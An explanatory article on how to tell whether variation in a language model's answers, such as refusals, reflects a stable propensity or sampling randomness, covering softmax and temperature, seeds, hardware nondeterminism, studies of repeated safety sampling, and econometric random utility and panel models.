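# Whether variation in a language model's answers reflects a fixed propensity or per-sample randomness

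## What varies when a model is asked the same thing twice

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It answers a prompt one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and a random draw usually picks one of them, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. If a model refuses a request on Monday and complies on Tuesday, people who test models for safety have to decide whether the difference reflects something lasting about the model or its circumstances, or only the random draw.

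A prompt is everything the model receives: the user's question, the developer's instructions and any earlier turns of the conversation. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) uses the word in this sense, and treats a model with fixed parameters as a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible responses to each prompt. A sample is one complete answer that the model generates from a prompt, with nothing carried over from earlier samples. For a model that acts over several steps, such as one that edits files and executes programs, the counterpart is a run, which is one complete attempt at the task. The response probability is the probability that one sample shows the behaviour in question, given the model, prompt and settings. For refusal, it is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers that count as refusals.

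*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws the usual distinction between a capability, which is what a system can do, and a propensity, which is what it tends to do. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's code of practice for AI expects developers to examine propensities, such as a tendency to hallucinate, as a source of risk separate from capabilities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) defines propensities as systematic tendencies in model behaviour and criticises the common practice of reporting one overall rate, because that rate depends on the mix of situations in the test. A propensity is therefore best understood as a model's stable tendency to show a behaviour, expressed as its response probabilities over a stated set of prompts and settings.

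### Twenty refusals in a hundred prompts

Suppose an evaluator sends a model 100 prompts, takes one sample for each, and counts 20 refusals. Two different models could produce this count. In case A, the model always refuses 20 of the prompts and never refuses the other 80. In case B, the model refuses each prompt with probability 0.2.

One sample per prompt cannot distinguish these cases, because the observed refusal rate on each prompt is either 0 or 1, whatever the underlying probability. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) makes this point about failure rates in general. The total number of refusals doesn't help an evaluator who has no independent knowledge of the right number. In case B, the total would vary around 20, and anything from 12 to 28 would be ordinary. A count of 23 would therefore fit case B, but it would fit equally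 well a model that always refuses 23 particular prompts.

A second sample for each prompt changes the picture:

| Outcome of two samples | Prompts in case A | Prompts in case B (expected) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two refusals | 20 | 4 |
| Two answers | 80 | 64 |
| One refusal and one answer | 0 | 32 |

In case A the two samples agree on all 100 prompts. In case B they agree on about 68, because the chance of two refusals is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and the chance of two answers is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which add up to 0.68. Random variation typically moves that count up or down by about 5, so it stays far below 100.

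Economists faced the same question decades ago in employment data. Heckman and Willis (1975), in *A Beta-Logistic Model for the Analysis of Sequential Labor Force Participation*, take an example from Yoram Ben-Porath. Half of a group of married women may have jobs in a given year because each woman has a 50 percent chance of working in any year, or because half of them always work and half never do. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, later described the possibilities with urns. Each person has an urn, draws a ball from it, experiences the event (such as having a job) if the ball is red, and puts the ball back. Identical urns correspond to case B, and urns that hold only red or only black balls correspond to case A. Urns with different mixtures lie in between.

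Heckman also describes an urn in which drawing a red ball adds more red balls, so the event makes its own recurrence more likely. This cannot happen when a language model with fixed weights (the numbers set by training) answers each time in a fresh context, because nothing about the first answer reaches the second. It can happen within one conversation, because an earlier refusal becomes part of the prompt for the next answer. On this point, a model evaluator's task is easier than a labour economist's, because a model can give independent answers to the same question, while people, as Wang (2025) remarks in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, cannot completely forget their previous thoughts.

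### A fixed probability is not a fixed answer

A model's refusal of a particular prompt can reflect both a fixed propensity and per-sample randomness. The weights, prompt and settings fix the probability of refusal, and each sample is a random draw with that probability, like a toss of a weighted coin. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) models this by giving each prompt *i* its own failure probability *p*ᵢ and treating every generation as an independent draw with that probability. Repeated samples are guaranteed to have the same outcome only when *p*ᵢ is exactly 0 or 1.

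Identical outcomes across repeated samples don't prove that a prompt's failure probability, *p*ᵢ, is exactly 0 or 1. The chance of seeing no failures in *N* samples is (1 − *p*ᵢ)ᴺ, so a prompt with a failure probability of 0.02 will produce no failures in five samples about 90 percent of the time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) describes an experiment with 100 samples for each combination of prompt and temperature, the setting that controls how widely sampling spreads over the possible next tokens. Failures occurred at a non-zero rate even when the prompt and settings stayed the same.

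The phrase "fixed or random" covers three separate questions. The first is whether the response probability is stable, so that the same prompt would have the same probability a week later. The second is whether the probability differs from prompt to prompt. The third is whether a given probability is near 0, near 1, or in between.

Stability, variation across prompts and predictability can combine in almost any way. In case B the probability of refusal is stable and identical across prompts, yet no individual answer can be predicted with confidence. A third model might refuse half of the prompts with probability 0.1 and the other half with probability 0.3. No prompt always gets the same answer from this model, and one sample for each of 100 prompts again gives about 20 refusals. Two samples per prompt would agree on about 70 of the 100 prompts, against 68 in case B, a gap much too small to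 detect with so few prompts. A second sample is therefore enough to separate the two extremes, but detecting milder differences between prompts takes more data.

A claim that a model's answers are stable applies only under stated conditions. In the experiment with 100 samples per combination, the overall failure rate rose with temperature, so a response probability measured at one temperature may not hold at another. A provider may also update a model without changing its name. This resembles another of Heckman's urns, in which someone randomly replaces part of the contents between draws, so old draws predict new ones less well as time passes.

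Broadwater and Broadwater ran 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a benchmark of safety-related requests, on the model Qwen 2.5 7B, first with 5 samples per prompt and then in a separate run with 150. The share of unsafe responses barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response roughly doubled, from 771 to 1,554.

The observed counts fall well between the two extreme cases. In case A, about 427 prompts (7.5%) would fail every time, and further samples would reveal no others. In case B, where every prompt has a failure probability of 0.075, about 1,840 prompts would fail at least once in 5 samples, and nearly all 5,694 would in 150. The failure probability evidently varies a great deal between prompts, and for a sizeable group it is low but not zero. The size of that group is less certain, because an automated judge labelled the responses and agreed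 with a human rater on only 80% of a sample of 200. Some of the rare failures are probably mislabelled answers.

Refusals show a similar pattern. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests, with five samples at each of four temperatures. Another model labeled each response as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. At the highest temperature, between 12.6% and 23.6% of the prompts received more than one label, depending on the model. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest share, and it refused about 79% of the time across all temperatures. If it had refused every prompt at that rate, about two thirds of the prompts would have produced both refusals and other responses in five samples. Most prompts therefore seem to have a refusal probability close to 0 or 1.

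Some kinds of request fall into this minority more often than others. Larsen found the labels least stable for requests to reproduce copyrighted material and most stable for requests about self-harm, although he assigned these categories afterwards by matching keywords. The models he tested are small by current standards, and it is not known whether the largest models have a similar share of in-between prompts.

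### Persistent for one unit, new for another

Statisticians call anything that affects an outcome but does not appear in the analyst's records a disturbance. A persistent disturbance keeps its value when the analyst observes the same unit again, while an occasion-specific disturbance takes a new value at each observation. Heckman and Willis call the first kind "permanent", such as a woman's unrecorded ability, which stays with her from year to year, and the second "transitory", such as a chance event that affects only one year.

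The "unit" in these definitions may be a prompt, a conversation, a model version or a training run. A factor can be called persistent only after the unit is specified.

If the unit is the prompt, the wording of a request is the same in every sample, and any effect it has on refusal persists. The wording changes from one observation to the next if the unit is the underlying request, which different users will phrase in different ways. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) introduces 10,000 prompts in clusters of close paraphrases, and describes models that accept one phrasing of an intent and reject another. An evaluator who samples a single phrasing a thousand times would learn its response probability very accurately but nothing about this variation.

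Reasoning models provide a second example. They write a stretch of intermediate text, the reasoning trace, before the final answer. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, collected 1,946 prompts, had each of four such models generate five traces per prompt, and then sampled five answers from every trace. They scored each answer for compliance on a scale from 0 to 1 and compared the spread of scores for a prompt as a whole with the spread for a single trace. For many prompts the spread shrank sharply once the trace was fixed, and for some it fell from around 0.5 to around 0. (Five answers will tend to show slightly less spread than twenty-five even if the trace has no influence, but that cannot account for a fall of this size.)

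Small differences in a reasoning trace can change whether a model complies with a request. For one prompt about identity theft, Yamaguchi and colleagues supplied the first sentence of the trace and let the model write the rest 15 times. The average compliance score was 0.00 when the sentence began with "someone is asking me" how to do it, and 0.98 when it began with "I'm trying to figure out" how someone might do it. The model produces a new trace each time it is given the same prompt, so the trace is a source of per-sample randomness, but it stays fixed across all answers sampled from that trace.

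The same applies to training, at a larger scale. A developer starts training from random numbers, and their effects on the finished weights are present in every sample from that model version. If the question is about the training method, these effects are a source of variation, because training a second model by the same method uses new random numbers. Wang accordingly lists training seeds among the possible sources of noise in evaluations.

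The grader can also introduce variation between samples. In Larsen's tests at temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 7B gave identical text in all five samples for 154 of the prompts, but the grader gave mixed labels for 9 of those prompts. Someone who looked only at the labels would have attributed that variation to the model.

### What changes for the evaluator

Cases A and B both begin with 20 refusals in 100, but they call for different decisions, for example about whether to retry. In case A, a user who is refused will be refused again however many times they resend the prompt. In case B, the chance that five attempts all end in refusal is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000.

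Attempts to fix the problem can also mislead. In case A the 20 refused prompts are worth studying, since they may share a topic or phrase that triggers the refusal. In case B chance determined which prompts were refused. If the developer then rewrites the model's instructions and retests only those 20, the model will answer about 16 of them even if the rewrite had no effect.

The forecast depends on whether the prompts will vary or one prompt will be repeated. For a new set of prompts from the same source, a 20% refusal rate is the sensible forecast in either case. If a product sends one prompt a thousand times, case B implies about 200 refusals, while case A implies either none or a thousand, depending on the prompt.

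Sampling randomness also makes comparisons between models less reliable. If two identical copies of the case-B model were each sampled once per prompt, their outcomes would differ on about 32 of the 100 prompts. One professional prompt writer interviewed for *Beyond One Output* (2026) called it "a huge problem" that a single output from one model could equally have come from another.

When each prompt is sampled several times, the ranking of two models can depend on the measure. Over five samples per prompt, the case-A model answers 80 prompts at least once and the same 80 every time. The case-B model answers practically all 100 at least once, but only about 33 every time. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) derives a condition under which "at least once" and "every time" rank models in opposite orders, as they do here. A developer whose product can retry would prefer the case-B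 model, while one who needs the same behaviour every time would prefer the case-A model.

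## Where the randomness enters when a model generates text

The probability of a complete answer depends on a series of random draws, one for each token, and on the settings that govern them.

### One token, step by step

From the prompt and the text so far, the model computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more likely token. Logits can be negative and have no fixed total, so the software has to convert them into probabilities. It divides each logit by the temperature, takes the exponential of each result, and divides each exponential by the sum of them all. The resulting numbers lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. This conversion is the softmax function, which Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, give in this form:

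*P*(*i*) = exp(*u*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ/*T*)

Here *u*ᵢ is the logit of token *i*, *T* is the temperature, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. A random number generator then picks one token according to these probabilities. Everything before that step is a fixed calculation, so with exact arithmetic the same weights and text would always give the same logits.

Suppose only two tokens have a realistic chance of being sampled, with logits 2 and 1. At temperature 1, their exponentials are 7.39 and 2.72, so the first token has probability 7.39/10.11, or 0.73. Only the gap between the logits matters, because adding the same amount to both leaves the probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the gap and raises the first token's probability to 0.88.

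| Temperature | Gap after division | First token | Second token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |

As the temperature approaches 0, the gap grows without limit and the first token's probability approaches 1. Software can't divide by zero, so at a temperature of 0 it always picks the token with the highest logit, a method called greedy decoding.

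### The same draw written as added noise

The sampler could instead add a random number to each scaled logit and take the token with the largest total. If the random numbers are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, in which the chance of a value below *z* is exp(−exp(−*z*)), this method chooses each token with exactly its softmax probability. Buchanan and Foster state this as a proposition.

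Token *i* has scaled logit *a*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ/*T* and noise *G*ᵢ, which add up to *X*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ + *G*ᵢ. If we define *E*ᵢ = exp(−*X*ᵢ), the token with the largest *X* has the smallest *E*. For any positive *t*, *E*ᵢ exceeds *t* when *G*ᵢ is below −ln *t* − *a*ᵢ, and by the Gumbel formula this has probability exp(−*t* · exp(*a*ᵢ)).

That is also the chance that an alarm clock has not yet rung at time *t*, if it rings at random with a constant rate *r*ᵢ = exp(*a*ᵢ). So each token has its own clock, and the token whose clock rings first is chosen. The probability density for clock *i* to ring at time *t* is *r*ᵢ exp(−*r*ᵢ*t*), and the chance that no other clock has rung by then is the product of exp(−*r*ⱼ*t*) over the other clocks. Multiplying these gives *r*ᵢ exp(−*Rt*), where *R* is the sum of all the rates. Integrating over *t* from zero to infinity gives *r*ᵢ/*R*, which is the softmax formula.

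In the example, the model picks the second token at temperature 1 whenever that token's noise exceeds the first token's noise by more than 1, which happens 27% of the time. Multiplying every total by *T* does not change which is largest, so the model can equivalently pick the token with the largest *u*ᵢ + *T* · *G*ᵢ, where the temperature sets the size of the noise. Economists call this kind of rule a random utility model, in which a person chooses the option with the highest sum of a systematic value and a random disturbance.

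Each choice of a token thus has a fixed part, the logits, and an occasion-specific part, the noise.

### What temperature zero leaves out

At temperature 0, an evaluator who samples the example prompt a hundred times gets the first token every time. The same would happen if the two logits were 2 and 1.99, or 2 and −10. If the second token begins an answer that the developer wants to prevent, the evaluator never sees that answer, but users who send the example prompt at temperature 1 would get it in about a quarter of their attempts.

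Greedy decoding doesn't reliably show a model's most likely behaviour. Suppose a model begins its reply with "I" 40% of the time, "Sure" 35% of the time and "Here" 25% of the time, and that "I" always leads to a refusal while the other two always lead to compliance. At temperature 1 the model complies 60% of the time. At temperature 0 it always refuses, because the 60% is split between two openings that are each less likely than "I".

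Many systems also truncate the distribution before sampling from it. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the two common methods. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds *p*. In the two-token example at temperature 1, a top-p setting of 0.9 keeps both tokens. A setting of 0.7 keeps only the first, which has a probability of 0.73, so the system always picks that token, as it would at temperature 0.

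Temperature and truncation are therefore among the settings that define a propensity, and a developer who deploys a model at temperature 1 should measure it at temperature 1. This can be difficult with hosted models, which run on a provider's computers. In *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), the economist Joshua Foster ran three models on local hardware, where he could set the temperature and switch off truncation. He also tested three models whose providers did not disclose all their sampler settings.

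### How one draw shapes the rest of an answer

The sampler draws new noise for every token in every sample. But each chosen token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next logits, so one draw can affect the rest of the answer.

Suppose a reply begins with "Sure" with probability 0.73 and "Sorry" with probability 0.27, and that the model complies in 98% of the replies that begin with "Sure" and 4% of those that begin with "Sorry". Before the first token, the chance of compliance is 0.73 × 0.98 + 0.27 × 0.04, or about 73%. After the first token, the outcome is nearly certain. Real models can behave much like this. In the identity-theft example from Yamaguchi and colleagues, the first sentence of the reasoning trace almost entirely determined whether the model complied.

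The effect also carries over from one answer to the next within a conversation. Foster asked six models to choose between two letters ten times in a row, giving each letter a probability of one half, and included the model's earlier choices in each new prompt. Independent draws would switch letters about half the time, but five of the six models switched in 80 to 99 percent of consecutive decisions. All 48 sequences from Gemma 4 contained exactly five of each letter, which independent draws would produce in only about 12 of 48. Although the sampler used fresh noise every time, choosing a letter made repeating it less likely. This is the opposite of Heckman's self-reinforcing urn, where drawing a red ball makes another red ball more likely.

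Ten answers from one conversation are therefore not ten independent samples. In a run of many steps, the dependence can be stronger, because an early action changes files or other parts of the environment as well as the text. If an agent randomly chooses between two plans at the start, most of what follows may depend on that choice, so a thousand recorded steps may contain only one independent sample of it.

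### What a fixed seed does

Samplers usually take their random numbers from a pseudo-random number generator, a formula that produces a long, random-looking sequence from a starting number called the seed. The same seed produces the same sequence. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) explains that at any temperature above 0, the seed determines which token the sampler picks from the model's distribution. If two runs use the same seed and everything else is identical, the whole answer repeats.

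An answer generated with a fixed seed may not be typical of the model. In the two-token example at temperature 1, about 27 of every 100 seeds lead to the second token. An evaluator who fixed one of those seeds would see the less likely token every time and might take it for the model's normal behaviour. Repeating the prompt a hundred times with one seed gives no more information about the response probability than a single sample.

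Using a hundred different seeds and recording them solves this problem, because the evaluator can estimate the probability and still replay any individual answer. Seeds also let the evaluator generate answers from two models with the same random numbers, a technique that *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* develops for comparing models. Repeatability doesn't make a model's answers correct, though, as *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) points out.

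### Why answers still vary at temperature zero

The same prompt often produces different answers even under greedy decoding, which uses no random numbers. *Randomness In Large Language Models* (Coqueret, Llull and colleagues, 2026) lists four sources of variation: deliberate sampling, numerical rounding, silent model updates, and expert routing, in which some models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. Setting the temperature to 0 removes only the deliberate sampling.

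Computers round numbers to a limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit number format commonly used for language models. Just above 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

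The graphics processors (GPUs) that run language models split long sums into parts and calculate them in parallel. The order of the additions can depend on the type and number of GPUs and on the batch size, which is how many requests the system processes together. On a hosted service, the batch depends on what other customers send at the same moment. According to Joshi and colleagues, the company Thinking Machines Lab considers this a primary reason most hosted models give varying answers to identical requests.

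Greedy decoding (temperature 0) removes the intended randomness, but rounding differences can still change the text when two tokens are almost tied. Most rounding differences have no visible effect, because the leading token stays ahead. In one case from Yuan and colleagues, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one answer, while "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another answer to the same question. At temperature 1, this shift would change the chance of "know" by about 3 percentage points. At temperature 0, it replaced one word with the other, and the model generated the rest of the answer from the new word.

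Yuan and colleagues measured the consequences for four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two of them reasoning models. With greedy decoding, they ran each test on 12 configurations, combining two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. The largest effect was for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems. With BF16, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the 12 configurations was 9.15 percentage points, which is the source of the paper's headline figure of "up to 9% variation in accuracy".

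The size of the test explains part of that number. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, a larger set, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point, even though its text differed between configurations on more than 90% of the problems. The two models without reasoning traces varied by less than 2 points on AIME'24. Rounding can change the wording of almost every answer while changing the average score only slightly, and there are more places for this to happen in a long reasoning trace.

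More precise arithmetic nearly eliminates the problem. With the 32-bit format FP32, the generated text differed on only 2.2% of the MATH500 problems, but FP32 doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Averaging many samples also helps. When Yuan and colleagues sampled 64 answers per AIME problem at temperature 0.7, the standard deviation of average accuracy across six configurations was below 0.9 points for every model. Sampling noise alone could produce a standard deviation of up to about 1.1 points with that many answers, so rounding had no clearly visible effect beyond it.

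The earlier experiments ran on machines that the researchers controlled, but Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, tested five models through hosted services: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, two Llama 3 models and Mixtral-8x7B. With the temperature at 0 and a fixed seed, they ran each of eight multiple-choice tests ten times, both with and without worked examples in the prompt. On some tests, accuracy differed by 5 to 15 percentage points between the best and worst runs.

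The abstract also mentions a gap of up to 70% between the best and worst possible performance. For the best possible score, Atil and colleagues counted a question as correct if the model answered it correctly in any of the ten repetitions. For the worst, they counted it as wrong if the model answered it incorrectly in any of them. Mixtral's scores on college mathematics were 75% and 3% by these measures. Both scores combine answers from all ten repetitions, so they don't show that any single repetition scored that high or low. The gap shows that Mixtral answered most of the 100 questions correctly in some repetitions and incorrectly in others.

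Atil and colleagues could only speculate about the cause, since they had no access to the providers' systems. But when they ran Llama-3-8B on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, its answers were identical every time. This suggests that the way providers serve the models causes much of the variation. All the models in both studies are now old, and neither study shows how large the effect is for current ones.

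*Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models* expresses the leftover variation as a temperature. It defines a system's background temperature as its effective temperature when the nominal setting is 0. This fits the picture of noise added to logits, since rounding also moves the logits slightly up or down. But unlike the sampler's noise, rounding errors are not independent draws from a known distribution, and on one machine with a fixed batch they may be identical each time.

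A silent update by the provider, by contrast, can change the response probability itself. According to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, a provider may change the weights, the division of text into tokens, the default instructions and the software that runs the model, among other things. Joshi and colleagues report that OpenAI returns an identifier called a system fingerprint, which helps users notice some of these changes. Sampling the same prompt at different times also helps. If a model refuses a prompt in 20 of 100 samples on Monday and in 70 of 100 on Friday, sampling noise is not a plausible explanation, and the evaluator should look for a change in the system.

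### Identical text, stable probabilities and stable meaning

Joshi and colleagues distinguish three standards of reproducibility, which differ in what has to stay the same. Bitwise determinism means that repeated answers are identical bit for bit. Distributional reproducibility means that individual answers may differ, but their frequencies stay the same across seeds, hardware and batches. Semantic stability means that the meaning or the task outcome stays the same, even if the wording changes.

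A model can be stable by one standard and not by another. In the hosted-model study, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten repetitions for 95% of the questions in a test about humorous names, but its wording was not identical across all ten for any question. The model in case B, which refuses every prompt with probability 0.2, has stable probabilities, but the meaning of its answers varies between samples. A model that always runs with the same seed can produce identical text every time, which leaves its other possible answers unknown.

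For measuring a propensity, stable probabilities are what count. Identical text is more useful for finding software errors and for auditing a particular answer.

Joshi and colleagues go further and argue against deterministic inference as a goal. They criticize Thinking Machines Lab, which treats variation from the serving system as a bug and has published methods that add numbers in a fixed order regardless of the batch. Joshi and colleagues object that always returning one standard answer hides a model's uncertainty and its rare dangerous outputs. This is a sound objection to testing only at temperature 0, but not to reproducible arithmetic. A system with a fixed order of additions can still sample at temperature 1 with a different seed each time, and the evaluator then knows that the variation comes from the sampler. The main drawback of such systems is that they run more slowly.

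### Asking a model to choose at random

A model can be bad at choosing random numbers even though its sampler makes random draws. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o for a uniformly random whole number from 1 to 100 in 200 separate calls at temperature 1. It answered 42 in 78% of the calls, compared with the 1% expected from a uniform draw. For numbers from 1 to 10, the model chose 7 in 97% of calls, and its coin flips came up heads in 85%. When the prompt ruled out 42, the most common answer became 37, at 52%.

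The sampler was working correctly in these tests. About 30 of the 200 coin flips came up tails, as expected if the model's probability of "heads" is around 0.85. The skew was in the logits, which the sampler does not set. Each flip was a random draw, but from a different distribution than the one requested in the prompt. Jang and colleagues reach the same diagnosis ("the failure is calibration, not randomness"), although they also claim, less accurately, that the draw "does not exist".

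Jang and colleagues also told the model to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and it answered A in all 200 calls. Raising the temperature would not fix this. On some of their tasks, the gap between the two highest logits was more than 14. Under the softmax formula, a 70/30 split requires the gap divided by the temperature to equal ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, so a gap of 14 would need a temperature of about 16.5. OpenAI's interface allows at most 2, and such a high temperature would also make every irrelevant token in the vocabulary more likely.

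When Jang and colleagues asked the model to write out the requested probabilities in a single answer, the result was almost exactly right, so the failure did not come from a lack of information about the target. They trace part of it to instruction tuning, the later stage of training that makes a model follow requests. They measured the failure as the share of answers that would have to change to match the target frequencies. This share averaged about 0.20 for three models before instruction tuning and between 0.34 and 0.54 afterwards. The preference for particular answers is therefore a lasting result of training, and it affects every sample.

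Models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, show similar patterns. In *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers*, Żatuchin (2026) asked six hosted models for six random numbers from 1 to 49, with 200 requests per model spread over four wordings. There are almost 14 million possible combinations, so even one repeat in 200 uniform draws would be unlikely. But each model's most frequent combination made up 22.5% to 68% of its valid answers, depending on the model. GPT-5.6 Luna never returned 42 among its 1,200 numbers, so not every model favoured that number.

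The wording also made a large difference. Grok 4.5's most frequent combination made up 8% of its answers when the prompt asked for "random numbers" and 72% when it asked for "lottery numbers". Żatuchin did not rule out that providers stored answers and returned them for repeated prompts, so some of the repeated answers may not have been fresh samples. He also runs a company that sells measurements of how brands appear in AI answers, although his data and code are public.

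The skew varies by task and language. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in one test, Kimi-K2.5 chose almost evenly in English but made the same choice every time in Chinese. In another test, which had more options, most models came close to an even spread. A result for one prompt in one language is therefore weak evidence about how a model makes random choices in general.

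Foster provides the most controlled evidence, because he ran three of his six models without truncation and at several temperatures. He told the models to choose one letter with a stated probability and another otherwise. When the probabilities were unequal and Gemma 4 had to answer immediately, it chose the more likely letter in all 23,040 replies, including those at higher temperatures. Reasoning before the answer generally made the choices more predictable. When he gave the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1, the average gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies fell from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less for all six models. The models therefore needed to be given a random number to choose letters at close to the stated probabilities.

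An even split can also arise without any randomness in the choices. In one version of a game that Foster used for another experiment, both options were equally good, and each was listed first in half of the prompts. After reasoning at temperature 1, Gemma 4 chose the first-listed option in all 1,440 replies. Each option therefore received exactly 50% of the choices, as a fair coin would give on average, but anyone who knew the order of the options could have predicted every choice.

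## How econometrics separates lasting differences from momentary shocks

Economists who study how people choose a car, a job or a way to get to work are nearly always in the position of someone who watches Foster's game without knowing the order of the options, because they never know everything that matters to the person choosing. Their standard tool is the random utility model, which splits the value of each option into two parts:

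*U* = *V* + *e*

Here *U* is the option's utility to the person, *V* is the part the analyst can calculate from recorded facts such as price and travel time, and *e* is the disturbance. The person chooses the option with the highest *U*, just as the Gumbel version of a language model's sampler picks the token with the highest total.

The formula can describe a person who does not choose at random. Train's *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* treats a choice as fully determined by the observed and unobserved factors together. The analyst uses probabilities because he or she does not see *e* and knows at most how likely its possible values are. Suppose that *V* for taking the bus rather than driving is 1, and that *e* follows the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve centred on 0. A commuter takes the bus when *V* + *e* is above 0, that is, when *e* is above −1. The chance of that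 is exp(1)/(1 + exp(1)), or 73%. This could mean that every commuter takes the bus on 73% of mornings, or that 73% of commuters take it every morning.

### What the disturbance contains

Textbooks usually credit *The structure of random utility models* (Manski, 1977) with listing four sources of apparent randomness in people's choices. The analyst may lack data on some features of the options, such as how crowded the bus is, or on some characteristics of the person, such as a dislike of crowds. Some of the data may be wrong. The analyst may also have used a proxy, such as a district's average income instead of the commuter's own. All four are gaps in the analyst's knowledge, so a commuter who follows a strict rule can still look random.

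People also make errors of their own, such as misjudging how long a trip will take. Hess, Daly and Batley (2018) point out in *Revisiting consistency with random utility maximisation* that the data often cannot separate a chooser's perception error from an analyst's measurement error.

The type of source does not determine how long the disturbance lasts. A commuter's dislike of crowds persists, while the crowding may change every morning. A mistake on one questionnaire affects only that questionnaire, but using a district average in place of the commuter's own income produces an error in the same direction year after year.

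### One person many times, or many people once

The random utility model originally described individuals. *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response* (Block and Marschak, 1959) developed an idea Marschak had proposed. According to Hess, Daly and Batley, Block and Marschak located the randomness in one person's choices over independent repetitions of the same task. Daniel McFadden, like other economists, was more interested in total demand, and he reinterpreted the model to describe a population in which tastes differ and each person chooses once.

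McFadden argued that two readings of a choice probability are formally equivalent. A 73% probability of taking the bus can mean that one commuter would take it on 73% of repeated trials, or that a randomly selected member of a large population has a 73% chance of taking it. The equivalence covers only one choice per person, so it can't be used to predict what the same person will do next time.

In *A measure of behavioral heterogeneity*, Apesteguia and Ballester (2022) construct three populations that choose between two options, *x* and *y*, in the same overall proportions. They measure heterogeneity as the chance that two randomly drawn people choose differently, which is 15/32, or 47%, for all three. The last column of the table adds the chance that one person chooses the same option twice, if repeated choices are independent.

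| Population | Share choosing *x* | Same person chooses alike twice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone chooses *x* with probability 5/8 | 62.5% | 53% |
| 5/8 always choose *x*, 3/8 always choose *y* | 62.5% | 100% |
| 1/3 choose *x* with probability 3/8, 2/3 with probability 3/4 | 62.5% | 59% |

Wilcox, in *Predicting Risky Choices Out-of-Context*, cites many experiments in which people saw the same pair of lotteries more than once and often switched their choice, even minutes later. He admits that a determined sceptic could still claim that every choice was certain when it was made and that the certainties changed between trials, but he knows of no theory that would motivate this claim. Tastes also differ between people, so most data contain variation both between people and within each person's choices, and the analyst has to estimate how much of each there is.

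### Splitting the disturbance in two

Data that follow the same people over several occasions are called panel data. The usual model for a yes-or-no choice in such data divides the disturbance into a persistent term, *a*ᵢ, and an occasion-specific term, *e*ᵢₜ:

*U*ᵢₜ = *V*ᵢₜ + *a*ᵢ + *e*ᵢₜ

The subscript *i* stands for the person and *t* for the occasion. *U* is now the advantage of yes over no, so the person says yes when *U* is positive.

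The simplest version of this model assumes that the occasion-specific terms are independent over time and equally variable for everyone, and that neither disturbance is correlated with the observed factors in *V*. But *Dissecting the random component of utility* reviews considerable empirical research and concludes that the disturbance is unlikely to be independent of the observed part, or to have the same variance across people, periods and places.

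If shocks last longer than one occasion, the analyst will overestimate the lasting differences between people. An illness that spans two annual surveys makes a person's two answers resemble each other, just as a stable taste would. Longer gaps between surveys help to separate the two, because *a*ᵢ links answers ten years apart as strongly as answers one year apart, while the effect of the illness fades. Repeating a question can also change the probability of each answer. Wilcox notes that in several experiments people chose safer lotteries more often as the trials went on. He thinks this is probably due to a small decrease in the random part of their decisions.

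Unequal variance distorts comparisons of preferences between groups. If one group of commuters has disturbances twice as large as another's, 62% of the first group will take the bus when *V* is 1, compared with 73% of the second. An analyst who assumes equal variance will wrongly conclude that the first group cares half as much about the bus's advantages as the second.

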